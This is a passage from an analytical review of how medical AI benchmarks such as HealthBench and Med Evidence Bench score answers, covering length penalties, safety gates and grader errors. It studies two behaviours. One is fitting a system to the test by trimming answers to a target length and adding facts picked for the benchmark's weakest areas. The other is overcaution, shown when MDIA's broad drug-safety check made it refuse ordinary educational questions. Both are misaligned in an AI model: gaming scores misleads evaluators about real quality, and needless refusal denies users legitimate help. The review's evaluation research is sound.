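Training raised KMed-31B's score on HealthBench Hard 18.9 points above Gemma's, but only 6.8 points after the length adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment reduced the gain from 12.3 points to 8.9. The adjustment removes more of the gain on HealthBench Hard mostly because the penalty rate there is higher. At HealthBench Professional's rate, about 14 of the 18.9 points would remain, and KMed-31B would be roughly level with Claude Opus 5.

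The scores for these four models are comparable with one another because the same developers tested them with the same grader, but not with the scores OpenAI published for HealthBench Professional, which used GPT-5.4 as the grader. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) quotes OpenAI's scores as 43.7 for answers written by physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. The similarity between that 59.0 and GPT-5.6-sol's adjusted 59.1 doesn't show that the two systems are equally good.

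Of the 525 tasks, 115 contain a follow-up message from the user. Some evaluation code passes only the last message to the model, which may then receive "give me a table" with no indication of the subject. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that passing the whole conversation raised their system's score by about 6 points, and they couldn't find out which method OpenAI had used. A difference of a few points between two developers' reports may therefore come from the test procedure.

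Other developers' own figures are even harder to compare. Baichuan-M4's developers report scores of 49.7 on HealthBench Hard and 55.1 on HealthBench Professional, while Cura 1T's developers report 36.8 and 66.2. According to KMed-31B's developers, teams produce such figures with different graders and settings, which they often don't state. They also note that Cura 1T's developers used feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data, so Cura 1T's scores may overstate how well it would do on new cases.

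### Editing answers to a target length

MDIA is a medical system that uses Google's Gemini models to process each question in a series of separately prompted steps. One step gathers information, another routes the question to a specialist or general prompt, and later steps write and check the answer. Its answers to HealthBench Professional initially averaged 4,383 characters. After Cruz and Rey-Blanco prompted the writing and checking steps to keep the main text within 3,000 characters, the average fell to 2,789.

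Their instructions were to cut things such as introductions, transitional phrases and headings over a single sentence, and to keep details such as drug doses, thresholds, time windows, warning signs and possible diagnoses. Rubrics tend to reward these details, but a doctor shortening a colleague's letter would also want to keep them. If the edit removes only filler, it makes the answer more useful to the reader as well as raising its score.

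Shortening the answers probably removed a little content that earned rubric points, along with filler. Cutting about 1,600 characters reduced the length deduction by 4.7 points, but the score with GPT-5.4 as grader rose by only 1.1, from 61.7 to 62.7. If nothing else changed, the shorter answers earned about 3.6 fewer rubric points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9 in the paper's tables, although one footnote reports a rise. The sampling error is about 2 points, so the true effect on either score could be close to zero.

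Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the limit removed no needed content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. But this count leaves out answers that lost only some of their points, such as an answer that dropped one of two required items.

Another part of the work looks more like fitting the system to the test. Specialist facts accounted for 94% of the points that an early version missed on positive criteria. The researchers then wrote prompts with selected facts for gastroenterology, eye disease and neurology, which together offered the most room for improvement on the benchmark, and reported the new scores on the same 525 tasks. The facts may well be correct and useful, but the score partly measures how well the researchers learned what earns points on these rubrics. Only testing on new cases could show how much of the improvement carries over.

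Cruz and Rey-Blanco also criticise the length deduction they had adapted to, because it treats a patient-specific contraindication or a reference the same as a redundant paragraph. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. These averages suggest that the relation between length and score isn't linear, but they don't establish an ideal length, because harder questions may attract longer or shorter answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco want clinicians to check how length relates to quality, and they would leave references out of the character count.

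### Voiding an answer for a critical error

Med Evidence Bench has a strict safety gate. For each case, physicians wrote positive criteria and a separate list of safety-critical errors. If the grader finds any of those errors, the answer earns nothing for the case, however many positive criteria it meets:

**score = points earned ÷ points available, or 0 if the answer contains any listed critical error**

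Most of the listed errors are errors of commission, such as altering a patient's reported test value or treating a missing result as normal. But the list can also include omissions, such as leaving out a calculation or correction that the case requires. An answer with a listed omission loses all its points, so points for communication or background knowledge can't make up for the missing step.

The gate catches only the omissions that physicians put on the critical list. On the 365 cases built from laboratory reports, the ten models met an average of 39% of the criteria for calculations and 16% of those for recommending next steps, but they triggered only 4.5% of the available safety penalties. Most missing calculations and recommendations evidently didn't count as critical errors. The cases had about two safety criteria each, so if these carried equal weight, the gate voided at most about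 9% of the answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a high safety score means only that the listed errors were uncommon.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* keeps critical errors separate from the score. Before seeing any answers, the physicians decide which safety requirements are mandatory in a case and which alternatives are acceptable. If an answer breaches a mandatory requirement, the evaluator keeps its other ratings but adds a flag that good ratings can't cancel. In the calf case, answer A would keep its 67% and carry a flag for failing to advise assessment today. A reader could then see both the dangerous omission and the quality of the rest of the answer, whereas a score of zero would hide the difference between answer A and a useless reply.

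The proposal also caps an answer's rating for seeking information at 2 out of 5 if it fails to ask for essential information, no matter how many other good questions it asks. For the woman with the swollen calf, a physician might decide that asking about breathlessness is essential and asking about hormones is only useful. That decision has to be based on what the model could know at the time, which avoids the hindsight problem in rubrics written from the later record.

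In their companion review, Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend safety limits that points earned elsewhere can't offset. The proposal is untested, and its developers say they don't yet know whether different evaluators would apply it consistently.

### What a gate costs when a ruling is wrong

Under ordinary scoring, a grader's mistake on one criterion changes the score only by that criterion's points. Suppose an answer to the calf question earns all 30 points, but the grader wrongly applies an 8-point penalty for failing to advise same-day assessment. The score falls to 22/30, or 73%. If that criterion were a safety gate, the same mistake would reduce the score to zero.

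Such mistakes matter more when critical errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain a critical error, a grader that catches 90% of those errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers will give a zero to 45 answers correctly and to about 48 wrongly. Roughly half the zeros would be mistakes, even though the grader judges about 95% of the answers correctly. The five answers whose critical errors it misses keep all their other points.

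Zhao and colleagues compared their grader with three physicians on answers to 159 laboratory cases. For critical errors, the grader scored a macro-F1 of 0.906 against the physicians' majority view, while the physicians averaged 0.930 against a similar standard. That is good agreement, but macro-F1 doesn't give the rate of false alarms. The answers also came from a single model, and the researchers didn't check the grader on the benchmark's 852 simpler scenarios, where the gate also applies.

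Physicians agreed less about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, and their agreement averaged 0.801. A gate that relied on that judgment would void many answers over ordinary differences of opinion. In the calf case, a physician could reasonably make same-day assessment a gate, because few colleagues would dispute it. Requiring the answer to name ultrasound would be a poor gate, because some doctors would start with a D-dimer test.

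Gates on omissions also strengthen the incentive to refer everyone. With ordinary 5-point criteria, a model gained by sending a patient to urgent care whenever the chance of an urgent case exceeded 17%, if a fifth of the non-urgent cases penalised a needless referral. Suppose a missed referral instead voids an answer worth 30 points. If p is the chance that the case is urgent, referring now pays when:

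**30 × p > 5 × 0.2 × (1 − p), which gives p > 3%**

If every non-urgent case carried the 5-point penalty, the threshold would rise to 14%. A developer who adds a gate for missed emergencies should therefore check how many non-urgent cases penalise needless referral. A threshold of 3% may be right for some emergencies, but the physicians should choose it deliberately.

Gates against dangerous content can make a system too quick to refuse. MDIA includes a check for dangerous combinations of drugs and patient conditions, such as loperamide for someone with diarrhoea and a fever. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied the check to every type of task, the system refused educational questions that merely mentioned drugs, and its score fell by 13.8 points in a trial of 50 cases. When they restricted the check to tasks such as writing prescriptions and discharge instructions, it raised the score by 2.2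 points on the full benchmark. Fifty cases give only a rough estimate, and the check is part of the system rather than the scoring, but a model trained on scores that include a broad safety gate could learn the same excessive caution.

For training, a partial deduction may work better than a gate. Lv and colleagues, who treat a rubric as a graph of dependent criteria, got better results from reducing the points for dependent criteria than from cancelling them.

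### Penalising excess directly

Length deductions apply equally to needless recommendations and necessary explanations, but a physician can write criteria that penalize only the needless material. The physician in the calf case could write one that deducts 5 points for recommending a CT scan of the lungs when the woman has no chest symptoms. Another could deduct points for a warning that comes only after a long list of harmless causes.

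HealthBench has criteria for clear and suitable communication, but they restrain length only weakly. On HealthBench Hard, training increased KMed-31B's average answer from about 2,600 to 4,100 characters. Its completeness score rose from 21.4 to 45.8, while its communication quality score fell from 73.0 to 69.8. Communication makes up a small share of the criteria, so this drop could offset little of the gain in completeness. Some of the longer answers may also have been easy to read.

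How often a penalty applies matters as much as its size. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rubric gives 7 points for recommending a certain test. Recommending it earns 0.7 points on average, so a 5-point penalty would have to apply in more than 14% of all cases to outweigh that gain. A 1-point penalty would also be enough if it applied in every case that didn't need the test, because the average loss would be 0.9 points. Small penalties in every rubric can therefore discourage indiscriminate testing better than large ones in a few.

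A general penalty of this kind, such as "recommends tests that the case doesn't need", would cover tests its author never thought of, but the grader would have to know which tests are needless. The appropriateness criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had this problem: a second model considered about half of the sampled failures unwarranted.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* gives evaluators more detailed guidance on several kinds of excess:

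- **Repetition:** the rating falls when repeated or irrelevant material makes the important reasoning hard to find. Brevity alone earns nothing, and explanations of uncertainty or safety don't count as excess.
- **Hedging:** an answer that tells the user to consult a doctor without addressing the specific uncertainty gets 2 out of 5. To reach 3, it has to say what is uncertain, for example that nobody can rule out a condition without a certain scan.
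- **Testing:** evaluators judge whether the tests suit the clinical question, regardless of how many the answer proposes, and give credit for a justified decision not to test.
- **Referral:** an answer gets no credit for naming several possible places to seek care. It has to choose a suitable level of care and say how soon the patient needs it.

The referral rule is especially useful against indiscriminate advice. An answer that tells the woman to "see a doctor, visit urgent care or go to an emergency department" would meet a criterion that only requires advice to seek care, but it would earn little credit under this rule because it leaves her to decide how urgently her leg needs care.

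These ratings still require judgment, so a grading model may apply them less reliably than it would check for one named item. Physicians could make the judgment in advance by listing both necessary and unsuitable actions. Wu and colleagues did this with about 42 rated actions per case, nearly four times the number of criteria in the median HealthBench rubric.
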